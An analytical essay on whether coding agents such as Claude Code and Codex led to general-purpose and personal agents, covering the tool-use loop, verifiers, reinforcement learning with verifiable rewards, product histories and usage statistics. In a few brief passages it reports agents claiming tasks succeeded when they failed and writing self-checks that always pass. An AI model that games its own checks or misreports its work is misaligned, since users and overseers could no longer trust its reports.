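# Coding Agents as the Precursor to General-Purpose Personal Agents

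## What a coding agent does and what is claimed for it

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a loop to complete software tasks. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so someone who asks it to fix a program has to copy the suggested code into the program, run it and report any error back. A coding agent changes the file, runs the program, reads the error and tries again on its own. Two widely used examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

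People soon found other uses for these programs, from tax returns to theatre tickets. Many in the industry concluded from this that debugging, installing packages and recovering from errors had prepared coding agents to become general agents, able to handle a person's or an organisation's wider computer work. This view is plausible, but it combines several claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence. Knowing what a coding agent does, command by command, helps to separate them.

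### The tool-use loop

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on a one-line definition: an agent based on a large language model "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool is an action that the model can request and other software can carry out, such as reading a file or searching the web. The OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, and other coding agents work in much the same way:

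1. The user types an instruction. The software around the model joins it to some standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a few facts about the computer, such as the current folder. The resulting text is the prompt.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces output. The output is either a message for the user or a request to use a tool.
3. If it is a request, the surrounding software carries it out. The model cannot run anything; it can only write, in an agreed format, which command it wants.
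4. The software adds the result to the end of the prompt, error messages included.
5. The model reads the longer prompt and chooses again.
6. The loop stops when the model writes a message for the user and requests no further tool.

The most important tool is the shell, a text interface for giving a computer commands. In Bolin's example, a user wants a diagram added to a project's README file. The model first requests `cat README.md`, a shell command that prints the file, and the file's text then becomes part of the prompt for the model's next choice.

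Codex sends the whole history to the model on every pass, so the prompt keeps growing. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, and when the history nears that limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Claude Code does something similar, and Anthropic warns in *How Claude Code works* that instructions from early in a conversation can get lost this way.

None of the six steps tests whether the work is right. Anthropic acknowledges in its glossary for Claude Code that unless the user supplies a check the agent can run, the agent alone decides when it has finished.

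### Harness, trajectory and verifier

The program around the model, which supplies its tools, instructions, memory and permissions, is the harness. de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, proposes four conditions that a program must meet to deserve the name. It must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation; give the model tools; manage what enters and leaves the prompt; and include at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience, such as a limit on which commands may run. (Researchers also use "harness" for the software that runs a benchmark. That is a different thing, since it grades the agent from outside.)

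The evidence suggests that what an agent achieves depends on the software around the model, called the harness, as well as on the model itself. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, ran the same models inside different products and found that the share of acceptable spreadsheets changed drastically with the product, although the accuracy of the numbers stayed fairly stable across the commercial products. The model and the harness are also hard to separate because, according to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), developers now train leading models with particular harnesses in the loop.

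A trajectory is the full record of an agent's actions and their results on one task. A verifier is a program or rule that checks whether the task's final result is correct. A trajectory can end with the agent reporting success even though the task failed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked". The verifier checks the airline's database for a reservation rather than relying on that message.

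Programmers often have a way to check a coding agent's work before it starts, because they write unit tests, which are small programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected answer. When a user tells Claude Code to fix failing tests, the agent might run them, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, make an edit and run the tests again. Rerunning the tests checks the edit without relying on the agent's opinion of its own work.

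### A folder of bank statements

In a hypothetical example from outside software, a user asks the agent to turn a folder of bank statements into a spreadsheet of the year's spending by category. Every step in the example is ordinary.

1. The model requests `ls`, which lists the files in the folder. There are twelve PDFs, one for each month.
2. The model writes a short script in the programming language Python to pull the payments out of each PDF, and runs it. Python halts at once with `No module named 'pdfplumber'`. The script relies on a package, a bundle of ready-made code, that this computer lacks.
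3. The model requests `pip install pdfplumber`, which downloads the package. This is installation.
4. The model runs the script again. It gets through January to August, adding rows to the spreadsheet as it goes, and then halts on September with `could not convert string to float: '45.00 CR'`.
5. The model prints the lines around the failure and finds that the bank has begun to put "CR" after refunds. It edits the script to remove the letters and count the amount as money coming in. This is debugging.
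6. The spreadsheet still holds eight months of rows from the halted run, and a plain rerun would enter them twice. The model deletes the half-finished file and starts afresh. This is error recovery: noticing that a step went wrong and repairing its effects before they spoil the result.
7. The model checks the totals. For each month it takes the opening balance, adds the money in, subtracts the money out, and compares the answer with the closing balance that the bank printed. All twelve agree.
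8. The model tells the user that the spreadsheet is ready, and the loop stops.

The missing package and the parsing error were easy to notice because Python halted and printed the cause. The duplicate rows were harder to notice because they produced no error message. The agent had to think of them, though the balance check would have revealed them if the agent hadn't.

Suppose, however, that the user pays a flatmate $900 a month through a payment app as a share of the rent, and the script files these payments under "gifts and transfers". The script still runs without an error, and the totals still agree, because moving a payment between categories leaves the sum unchanged. By December the spreadsheet understates the user's housing costs by $10,800, and the agent has reported success. This is a silent failure, a wrong result that produces no error message. Checking the totals more carefully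 would not reveal the mistake, because they don't show what the payments were for, and that information may not be anywhere in the folder.

Models make mistakes of this sort in practice. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the questions that mortgage officers ask about applicants' bank statements, and it mentions almost the same puzzle, whether a monthly payment to a roommate counts as rent. The models received the transactions as clean, structured lists, so they had no PDF to parse. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still scored only 80.8% on a measure that penalises both missed items and wrongly included ones. The researchers read its 36 wrong answers to questions that called for a list of transactions and attributed 12 of them to misclassified transactions, the largest group. They also asked each question again with different documents, and a wrong answer the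 second time was 10.7 times as likely after a wrong first answer as after a correct one. The errors were mostly consistent misunderstandings rather than guesses, so a second run would not have been much protection.

The balance check in step 7 is also better than many that agents devise, because it uses a figure that the bank produced independently. In one of the spreadsheets that Poeltl and colleagues examined, an agent had set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then added a check that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which is true of any average.

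Such agents may still be able to do the job. In Transformer's *Claude Code is about so much more than coding*, a writer with no coding experience describes having Claude Code draft a tax filing from bank statements and invoices, and reports that it got everything right. The writer may well be right, but this is one person's account of one filing, and a reader of the finished draft could miss an error such as a misfiled payment.

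### Coding, general-purpose and personal agents

The agent in the example wrote code, but the user wanted a spreadsheet and may never look at the script, so it is not obvious whether to call it a coding agent. A general-purpose agent is meant to carry out many kinds of computer work, and the distinction between the two is partly a matter of packaging. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, Willison (2026) judged Anthropic's general agent, Cowork, to be ordinary Claude Code with a less intimidating interface and access to only a restricted area of the disk.

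Coding agents differ more sharply from agents that have a fixed set of tools. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) describes a simple banking agent that can only read a balance, withdraw, deposit and transfer. Its designers can put safeguards into each of those four tools. A coding agent writes its own tools as it works, so it can do far more, but the model has to get much of the business logic right itself.

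A personal agent is a general-purpose agent with lasting access to one person's accounts, files and history, and it sometimes acts unprompted. *Pi* (Ronacher, 2026) explains that the best-known example, OpenClaw, is built on a small coding agent called Pi. OpenClaw's creator connected that agent to a chat channel. A personal agent can therefore run the same loop as a coding agent but with different access. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that the user can go back, but Anthropic notes that no such copy can reverse an action on a remote system. If an agent misreads the $900 payment while making a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet will be wrong. If it also has access to the bank account and instructions to cut down on gifts, the same mistake might lead it to cancel the rent.

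### Three claims

The thesis that coding agents were the precursor to general ones comes apart into three claims:

- (Means) Code and a shell are a sufficient means of action for much computer work.
- (Transfer) Skills that models learned on software carry over to other work.
- (Ease) Software was the easiest place to develop these skills first.

(Means) and (Transfer) are separate claims, but OpenAI conflates them in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. The passage starts from the premise that "everything is controlled by code" and goes on to say that work on coding "laid the foundation" for a broader agent. (Means) could be true without (Transfer). A shell might be the right tool for bookkeeping even if a model could learn bookkeeping only from bookkeeping. The close relationship between Claude Code and Cowork therefore supports (Means) but is very weak evidence about (Transfer). Similarly,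 if (Ease) were true without (Transfer), coding agents would have come first without helping to develop more general ones.

The case for (Means) is that a shell lets an agent combine whatever is already on the computer. Shihipar (2025), in *Claude Agent SDK [Full Workshop]*, argues that developers need not define a separate tool for every job, because an agent can find existing commands, save intermediate results to files and operate programs such as the office suite LibreOffice. The Transformer article goes too far in saying that the question to ask of a task is whether it "can be done digitally", since an old accounting program that responds only to mouse clicks is digital, but a script may be unable to operate it. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use, the Skills API* recommends the company's separate screenshot-based tool for applications "never built for automation".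 Transformer's writer had also given Claude Code control of a web browser, so the theatre booking in that article is poor evidence for what an agent can do with code and a shell alone. Evidence against (Means) would be a large share of everyday tasks that an agent confined to code cannot do, or does worse than the same model working through the screen or through fixed tools. The misfiled rent would not count, because the agent had the tools to type "rent" instead of "gifts" but lacked the knowledge to do so.

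(Transfer) is the claim that gives "precursor" its meaning, and it is harder to test. Developers train today's models on many things at once, so the models' skill at both coding and office work does not establish it. One could test it by training a model further on software tasks alone and then measuring it on other work. Flat or falling scores would count against the claim, and so would an equal gain from the same amount of training on unrelated material. Bad habits may also transfer. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that training on code, where a failed step usually produces an error, teaches agents to treat a script that runs as a finished task.

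Poeltl and colleagues sorted agents' spreadsheet errors by cause. Among the wrong attempts of the 12 Claude and GPT agents, 85% came from misreading the instructions or poor professional judgment, and 13% from faults in building or delivering the workbook. For eight weaker agents, the figures were 52% and 47%. The stronger agents made far fewer building errors but no fewer errors of reading and judgment, which is roughly what one would expect if technical skill carried over from coding and judgment did not. The comparison is suggestive but doesn't test transfer, because the two groups of models differ in much besides their training on code.

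The usual argument for (Ease) is that software is easy to check, because the code either runs or doesn't and the tests either pass or fail. It would count against the claim if there were another kind of work with equally easy checks and equally plentiful material, where developers made the same effort and agents learned the same skills just as early. So would evidence that developers chose software mainly because programmers would pay for it, or because they were programmers themselves. Nobody is likely to settle the matter by experiment, since history can't be rerun. It is also easy to overstate how simple software is to check. Poeltl and colleagues point out that agents often produce verbose code that is difficult to maintain, despite their progress on standard coding benchmarks, and unit tests don't detect that.

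## Why software suited agents first: the theoretical argument

Two essays from 2025 put the usual argument for (Ease) in general terms. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, starts from the fact that many problems are much easier to check than to solve. A sudoku may take an hour to fill in and a minute to check. Some problems run the other way: anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is healthy. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Five properties make a task suitable:

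1. People agree on what a good solution is.
2. A check takes a few seconds.
3. Many checks can run at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions, rather than only sorting right from wrong.

In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy (2025), a co-founder of OpenAI, gives three conditions for an AI system to be able to practise a task: it can start afresh, it can make a great many attempts, and an automatic process can reward each one. The first condition is not on Wei's list, and it matters a good deal outside software. For example, it is easy to check whether an agent has bought the right train ticket, but the agent can't buy the ticket repeatedly for practice.

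Neither essay tests its claim. Wei's main evidence is that most popular AI benchmarks were easy to check and that AI has since solved them. But Wei also says that a benchmark without most of the properties that make a task easy to check would struggle to become popular. If so, this evidence leaves out the hard-to-check tasks.

### Automatic tests and the learning signal

Software has most of Wei's properties once somebody has written tests for it. Reading another person's code to see whether it works is slow, but a computer can run good tests on many solutions in seconds. Writing the tests does the hard part of the checking in advance. But Alperen Keles, whose writing on verification Wei recommends, points out that a machine checks only the facts that a person chose to state, and doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same system.

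Scheduling is closest to software in this respect, because a program can check that a meeting falls within everyone's free hours. A program can also compare a purchase's item, price and delivery address with the request. It can confirm an email's recipient and attachment, but it can hardly judge whether the wording will offend or whether replying was wise at all.

Tests matter for training because of a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic check determines its reward. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, used it to train an open-weight model on 1,700 programming tasks, after which the model did better on all six coding benchmarks they tried. The method works like this:

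1. The model attempts the same task several times, eight in this study. Chance plays a part in what a model writes, so the attempts differ.
2. When an attempt ends, software runs the task's tests on whatever the agent has left behind and turns the results into a number, the reward. The agent never sees the tests for the requested change, so it can't write code merely to satisfy them.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the spread of rewards in the group (the standard deviation).
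4. It adjusts the model so that the choices made in above-average attempts become likelier and those made in below-average attempts become less likely.

Nobody shows the model how to do the task. In a passage Willison quotes, Karpathy says that models trained this way learned for themselves to break problems into intermediate steps and to go back and forth until they worked things out. These sound a lot like the habits an agent needs for debugging.

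The method learns only from differences between attempts. Suppose that an attempt earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. If one attempt out of eight passes, the average is 0.125, and the adjustment favours the attempt that passed over the seven that failed. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. The same is true if all eight pass. When each attempt passes independently with probability q, the chance that a group of eight teaches nothing is

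q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸.

For a task that the model solves one time in ten, q⁸ is negligible and 0.9⁸ is 0.43, so 43% of groups yield no learning signal. That share rises to 66% for a task it solves one time in twenty and 92% for one in a hundred, but is below 1% for a task it solves half the time. Pass/fail rewards therefore waste the most effort on the tasks where the model most needs improvement.

Mehta and colleagues avoid much of this problem with partial credit, which rewards an attempt for the share of the requested checks it meets. An attempt that meets 3 of 12 checks scores 0.25. In a group of eight attempts where none finishes the task, four might meet 3 checks, three might meet 6 and one might meet 9. Pass/fail scoring gives all eight a zero. Partial credit gives an average of about 0.41, and after step 3 the scores become roughly −0.9, +0.5 and +2.0, so the model learns to do more of what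 led to nine checks. Partial credit can't help when all eight attempts meet the same number of checks, including when they all meet none.

One risk is that an agent might pass new checks by breaking things that used to work. On the study's 1,000 repository tasks (a repository is a project's code together with its history), a second set of tests therefore covers what the program could already do. An attempt that meets all 12 new requirements but fails one of 100 old tests scores zero. This safeguard took fairly little work to build because programmers had often written such tests for their own use, whereas nobody has written tests for what must stay the same in an inbox.

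Still, the training signal for software takes expert work to produce. Experts wrote all 1,700 tasks, and for about half of the repository tasks they also wrote extra tests of existing behaviour. A company could pay experts to write tasks about calendars and purchases, and Surge AI, where Mehta and colleagues work, has also trained models on simulated office work. On this point, software's advantage seems to me to be only that its training signal costs less to produce.

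### What else software offers an agent

A test checks the result at the end, but an error message appears during the work and often identifies the faulty line, so it helps an agent finish a task as well as learn from it. Everyday services produce error messages too, but mostly for invalid requests, not for valid requests that differ from what the user wanted. An email to a nonexistent address bounces, but one addressed to the wrong Sam is delivered as usual. A shop's website will accept an order for the wrong size, even though it would reject an expired card. Calendar software may warn of a clash, but it can't detect that the user meant 3 p.m. in another time zone.

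Software has mistakes of this sort too. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, which a model wrote from the transcript of a talk, Karpathy (2026) recalls an agent that matched customers' payments to their accounts by email address. The code was plausible but would fail for anyone who paid with one address and logged in with another.

Karpathy's condition that a system can start afresh is easy to meet in software. A repository is only files, so a computer can copy it into a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and delete the sandbox after the attempt. Mehta and colleagues ran 128 attempts at each of 108 training steps, about 13,800 in total. A developer can copy a mailbox or a calendar just as easily, but not the people who respond to the emails and invitations. Scripts or other models have to stand in for them, and an agent that practises on these stand-ins learns how the stand-ins react. A mock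 shop is a more realistic substitute than a mock colleague, because shops respond to orders much more uniformly than colleagues respond to emails.

Sandboxes help in training. In real work, programmers rely on version control, software such as Git that lets them return to earlier states of a project. They also tend to have the agent open a pull request, a proposed change that a person can review before it joins the project. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*, Harrison Chase, co-founder of LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, argues that long-running agents are best at work like this, where they produce a first draft, because they aren't reliable enough to go unreviewed. An email agent can save drafts too, but little can be done once a message is sent. A shopping agent can fill a basket for someone to review, but after the purchase,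 refunds are slow and sometimes partial. A meeting can be moved back to its original time, though the guests may have already rearranged their day.

Language models are well suited to text, and nearly everything a programmer handles is text, including code, commands, error messages and logs. Email is text too. So are calendars and shops when they offer an API, an interface through which programs exchange structured data. But most companies still design their software for people clicking through screens, according to Karpathy's summary. In early 2026, Chase judged that agents had clearly worked better with code than with browsers.

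Programmers also publish an unusual amount of their work. Sites such as GitHub hold bug reports, the changes that fixed the bugs, and often tests that failed before the fix and passed after it. Models can learn from this text directly, and developers can turn the bugs into training tasks, using the tests to check solutions. Mehta and colleagues cite several projects that build large numbers of training environments from real repositories. Agents now add to this public record. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Coding as the epicenter of AI progress*, reports that by September 2025 one public dashboard showed over a million merged pull requests from the web version of Codex. Email, orders and calendars, by contrast, are mostly private. A company could train on its own archive, but sent mail doesn't show whether each message should have been sent.

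Programmers were also good early customers. They can read an agent's output, work out why it failed and fix it, and in September 2025 some were paying $100 a month or more to use Anthropic's best model in Claude Code. Many people would pay for an agent to handle their email, but fewer of them could diagnose its faults. OpenAI's own staff were users too. Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, explains in OpenAI's *Codex is for Everyone* (2026) that the company wanted useful models partly to speed up its own development.

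### Writing the missing tool

The ability to code also gives an agent an open-ended set of actions, because the agent can write its own tools.

Davis Treybig, a venture investor, gives the example of ChatGPT, which used to have special tools for panning and zooming across a user's picture. It now writes image-processing code, so it can also do many things nobody planned for. Code also lets an agent combine steps. Suppose an agent has to fetch the accounts of 500 companies and score each one. With fixed tools, the model typically requests and reads the accounts one company at a time, which takes hundreds of passes through the tool-use loop. With code, it writes a short program that goes through the list, then runs it once. Treybig argues that this is cheaper and less prone to mistakes, and he expects all agents to become coding agents.

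Chase is more careful, seeing no real replacement for code in the "long tail" of unusual requests but allowing that code may matter less for a job that comes up repeatedly. Asked whether coding agents are simply agents, Chase answered that a general-purpose agent may well be a coding agent, but a coding agent may not be general-purpose, because developers have tuned many of today's coding agents for coding.

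This is a good argument for (Means), although Treybig invests in such companies and Chase sells to them. It has limits, because writing a script that places an order doesn't give an agent an account with the shop, permission to spend money, or the knowledge that the $900 was rent. The argument also makes (Transfer) somewhat more plausible, since an agent that practises shell commands on software is practising the commands it would use to sort a folder of invoices. But this applies only to how the agent acts, and whether it also learns anything about which invoices matter is an open question.

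### Rival explanations

Software could have all these properties without their being the reason that coding agents came first, and without coding agents having led to general ones. There are at least three rival accounts, and they make different predictions:

- (General improvement) Models got better at everything, and general agents would have arrived anyway. If so, stronger models should do better at office work even when they have had little training on code, and extra training on software should bring no special benefit.
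- (Revenue) AI companies chose code because it paid. If so, progress should follow spending, and an equally lucrative field should have advanced as fast even where nobody could check the results automatically.
- (Other checkable work) Mathematics and search are easy to check too. If checkability is what matters, training on them should have produced general agents just as readily.

(General improvement) has a fair amount of support. Chase observes that AutoGPT, an early experiment, already ran a language model in a loop, and that it didn't become useful largely because the models weren't good enough. According to VentureBeat, he adds that developers couldn't improve their harnesses until models could run in them. Sottiaux says people began using Codex outside coding when GPT-5 was released, and he credits a jump in the models' general reliability. The learning-signal calculation also supports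 (General improvement), because a model that almost never succeeds at a task learns almost nothing from practising it, so it needs some general ability first.

But none of this shows that coding was unnecessary. Karpathy says that AI companies train their leading models on huge collections of checkable tasks, many of them coding tasks, so better general models come partly from training on software. Agents also needed more than better models. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* attributes slow early progress on one project to an underspecified environment and missing tools, not to any incapacity in Codex. We therefore can't distinguish (General improvement) from (Transfer) by the order in which products appeared.

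Revenue is surely part of the explanation. Karpathy says that companies build more training environments for work that is worth more money, and gives code as an example. His other examples show that even easily checked tasks need developers' attention before models do them well. The number of letters in "strawberry" is easy to check, yet models were notorious for getting it wrong until developers dealt with it.

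Money alone does not seem to be enough either. Chat was OpenAI's main business in 2025, with close to a billion users, yet Lambert thought the quality of models' prose had levelled off while their coding kept improving. This would be expected if good prose is hard to check. But it is one observer's impression, and companies may have put less effort into chat because it was already good enough. Money and checkability are compatible explanations in any case, since companies had a reason to spend money on code and checkable results made that spending more effective.

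Yang (2026), in *LLM’s Verification Problem*, lists coding, mathematics and web search as tasks that take less work to check than to do. Mathematics arguably came first, since researchers established reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics and instruction following before moving to long software tasks. Kim notes in *rethinking verifiability* that a coding task can come with its own tests, whereas a competition problem needs an answer key. That difference is not decisive, because proof assistants such as Lean can check a formal proof without an answer key. A more important difference is that a model can solve a mathematics problem without acting on a computer system, so it has no packages to install or half-finished files to clean up. If mathematics did not lead to general agents, that is evidence against checkability as a complete explanation, but not against the idea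 that software gave models a place to practise using a computer.

Search is a harder case for (Ease). Its checks are weaker than Yang suggests, because clicking on a link shows that the page exists but not that it supports the claim. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* describes an AI-generated biography of the programmer Tim Bray. Some of the cited sources did not support the text at all, and the biography contained subtle errors that only Bray would have caught. Even so, search agents did not lag far behind coding agents. Chase recalls that Claude Code, the Deep Research agents and the general-purpose agent Manus all took off around the middle of 2025 and ran the same basic loop.

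## How coding tools came to be used for other work: products and usage records

Companies were trying to build general agents well before anyone had a useful coding agent. In December 2021 OpenAI presented WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions using a text-only web browser. It could search, follow links and quote passages, but it couldn't fill in a form. In September 2022 the start-up Adept demonstrated ACT-1, a model that operated websites by clicking, typing and scrolling. AutoGPT followed in March 2023. It ran GPT-4 in a loop to pursue any goal the user typed, and could search the web, store files in a folder and run Python programs.

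AutoGPT could run code but still tended to get stuck, which suggests that the ability to run code is not enough to make a general agent work. The coding agents that came next attempted less. In April 2024, researchers at Princeton released SWE-agent, which gave a model commands for searching, viewing and editing files and had it fix bugs that people had reported in real projects on GitHub. With GPT-4, it fixed about one in eight. Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI released Codex that April, at first only as a command-line program.

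Developers therefore aimed for general agents first, but coding agents were among the first agents that people found worth paying for. (Ease) predicts this order, though search agents such as OpenAI's Deep Research arrived just as early. The later history is more informative because three coding agents became broader tools.

### From Claude Code to Cowork

Anthropic's staff were soon using Claude Code for research and note-taking as well as programming. In September 2025 the company renamed its kit for outside developers from the Claude Code SDK to the Claude Agent SDK. The kit includes Claude Code's harness, so a developer who wants an agent to sort insurance claims, for example, gets the loop, file handling and shell ready-made, and adds instructions and access to the claims. In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork for people who don't program, and Willison found that it was built on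 Claude Code.

This is a very direct line of descent, but only between harnesses, so it remains weak evidence about (Transfer).

### From Codex to ChatGPT Work

OpenAI released a desktop app for Codex in February 2026. An update for developers then let Codex operate other programs on the user's computer and added 111 plugins, most of them connections to outside services. Engadget's *OpenAI's latest Codex update builds the groundwork for its upcoming super app* quotes the company's intention to "broaden it up to a wider audience" later.

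That audience included office teams. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (April 2026) describes agents that a team sets up once and then shares. They run on Codex in the cloud, so each can store files and write and run code, but most of the examples are office work. OpenAI's accountants built one for the month-end close, the routine in which a company reconciles its books. The agent prepares journal entries and reconciliations, and attaches its inputs and control totals so that a person can review them. Control totals work like the balance check in the bank-statement example, and they also miss misfiled expenses.

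In June, Thibault Sottiaux, newly promoted from head of Codex to run OpenAI's core products, told Fortune (2026) that the company wanted a single agent for everything from quick questions to planning and booking a trip. In a WIRED profile, *Meet the OpenAI Engineer Leading ChatGPT’s Biggest Transformation Yet*, Sottiaux says the engineering would mostly consist of converting Codex into a general-purpose agent and then merging it into ChatGPT. The agent might write a program, call an API or browse the web, and the user wouldn't see which.

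OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), published on 9 July, announced the resulting product, ChatGPT Work, and describes it as an agent with "Codex technology built-in" that makes spreadsheets, slides and documents, works on a schedule, and can keep working on a project for hours. On the same day, OpenAI merged the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app. OpenAI (2026) now also offers outside developers a managed version of the Codex harness, much as Anthropic does with its Agent SDK.

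Ty Geri, the product manager for ChatGPT Work, credits code for this breadth, arguing in The Standard's *OpenAI unveils long awaited super app as rivalry with Anthropic intensifies* that the model's ability to code can solve problems in every industry. But OpenAI also built fixed tools, such as a plugin that reads a calendar, and let Codex operate other programs by clicking on the screen. It would have had little reason to build either if code and a shell had been enough for office work. The history of Codex therefore supports a weaker version of (Means), in which the agent does much of its work through code and uses other tools for what code can't reach.

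### From Pi to OpenClaw

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, which was called ClawdBot and then MoltBot before it became a sensation in late January 2026. It contains Pi, a coding agent written by Mario Zechner. Ronacher, a friend of Steinberger's, says both programs follow the idea that language models are very good at writing and running code, and that an agent should make the most of this.

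Pi takes the idea unusually far. It has no built-in support for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting ready-made tools to a model. A user who wants a new ability asks Pi to write an extension, and Pi writes it, reloads itself, tests the result and repeats these steps until the extension works. Ronacher, for instance, no longer uses ready-made tools for browser automation, because the agent has its own instructions for controlling Chrome through the browser's developer interface, which makes browsing a coding task too. When a tool breaks in the middle of a job, Ronacher can open a side branch of the conversation, have the agent repair the tool there, and return to the job without filling the prompt with details of the repair.

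In this arrangement, debugging is useful to a personal agent. An agent that wrote its own connection to a calendar will have to fix it, as a programmer would, when the calendar service changes its format. This gives (Transfer) a plausible mechanism for one group of skills, those that keep the agent's own tools working. But Ronacher is an experienced programmer who specified each extension and was well placed to notice a bad one. OpenClaw lets people use the same machinery through a chat window, on accounts where a mistake has real effects, and those people may not be able to spot a bad extension.

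This line of products then joins the one that began with Codex. Miller (2026), in *Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI to Revolutionize Personal Assistants*, reports Steinberger's move in February. Latent Space, in the notes to a podcast about ChatGPT Work, credits OpenClaw with inspiring persistent environments, scheduled tasks and personal agents. In September OpenAI presented its own personal agent, Dots. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems among its uses. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud. According to ClawBeat's *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (2026), a summary of the newsletter Ben's Bites, a Dot passes longer tasks to Codex or ChatGPT Work and reports back on their progress. A descendant of the program that OpenAI first released for fixing bugs may therefore handle personal requests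 such as rearranging a holiday.

### Agents that began in the browser

Some general agents did not develop from coding agents. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, operated websites using screenshots and mouse clicks. OpenAI later combined it with Deep Research in ChatGPT Agent, which had a command line as well as a browser. Manus, which a Chinese start-up launched in March 2025 for tasks of every kind, gave its model a virtual computer with a browser and a shell. The developers of ChatGPT Agent and Manus added code execution to products that had not started as coding tools. This is better evidence for (Means) than the history of Cowork, where Anthropic kept a shell that was already there.

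Coding agents also took on features of browser agents. Codex gained a browser and the ability to operate other programs. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, it also began to retire Atlas, its separate web browser with a built-in agent, and it says the new product's browsing features draw on what it learned from Atlas. Coding agents and browser agents seem to be converging on a single design with a shell, a browser and connections to particular services, and it matters less and less which of these a product started with.

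It is less clear whether Meta's Muse supports (Means). It would if it writes and runs code when somebody asks it to plan a trip. *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026) and TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) both present Dots as a rival to Muse, but this is not evidence that Muse works that way, because products can compete for the same customers without working alike.

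### What people do with Codex

Usage records are better evidence of how people use these tools than product announcements, which describe what a company hopes people will do. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a large study of usage records in June 2026.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares three groups of people who use Codex or ChatGPT: people with personal accounts, members of outside organisations with business accounts, and OpenAI's own staff. Language models sorted the requests by kind of task and user, and the researchers did not read anyone's messages. For a small sample of personal accounts, the models also estimated how long each task would take an experienced person. The researchers measured activity mainly in output tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes.

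The three groups turned out to be very different in early June:

| | Personal accounts | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex in the past 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who used a "skill" that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |
| Codex users who never ran two tasks at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

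The first two rows differ so much because an agent writes a lot of text. Fewer than 1% of personal users used Codex, but they generated 16.5% of all personal users' tokens there, so the average Codex user produced more than 16 times as much in Codex as the average user produced in both products together. For the same reason, Codex generated 88.3% of all engineers' tokens in outside organisations, but only 26.8% of the average engineer's. If nine lawyers each generate 1,000 tokens in ChatGPT and a tenth generates 9,000 in Codex, then Codex has produced half of all the tokens but only 10% of the average lawyer's, because nine of the ten have never used it. Among the actual lawyers in these organisations, Codex produced 17.6% of all tokens and 1.9% of the average lawyer's.

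Tokens are also a poor measure of work done. An agent that rewrites a failed script three times produces more tokens than one that gets it right the first time, so the 99.8% figure shows only that OpenAI's staff run Codex a great deal. The products also overlap more than the percentages suggest, since 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one outside tool and almost 40% of Codex turns used none.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports that between August 2025 and June 2026 the number of users who aren't developers rose 137-fold among personal accounts, 189-fold in organisations and 12-fold within OpenAI. These multiples are large partly because the starting numbers were small. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that at the end of the period knowledge workers still made up only about 20% of the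 5 million weekly users, though their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers.

The method may also have exaggerated the growth. Johnston and colleagues labelled each user by the kind of request they made most often in the 30 days before 11 June 2026, then traced the groups back to August 2025. Someone who tried Codex for office work in the autumn and then stopped using it would have no label. If such people are missing from the early counts, the rise looks steeper than it was.

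Software remained the largest use in all three groups. The most common tasks were writing, understanding and checking code, managing applications and keeping systems running. OpenAI's staff also used Codex for research, planning, recruiting and sales. But more than a quarter of what people in the company's business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding. Some of Codex's spread beyond engineering teams therefore comes from accountants and marketers writing software, not from using Codex for accounting or marketing.

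The categories also limit what the study can add on (Means). The classifier sorted each request by the outcome the user wanted and ignored incidental use of tools. If a user asks for a spreadsheet and Codex writes a Python script to make it, the request counts as knowledge work. That is a sensible way to find out what people want from an agent, but the shares don't show how often the agent wrote code to produce those outcomes, and testing (Means) requires that information.

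Johnston and colleagues found that people were also making larger requests. In December 2025, 2.1% of the sampled personal users made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more, by the model's estimate. By May 2026, 25.6% did. These figures measure what users asked for, so a user who asked for an accounting system and got a broken one counts the same as a user who got a good one.

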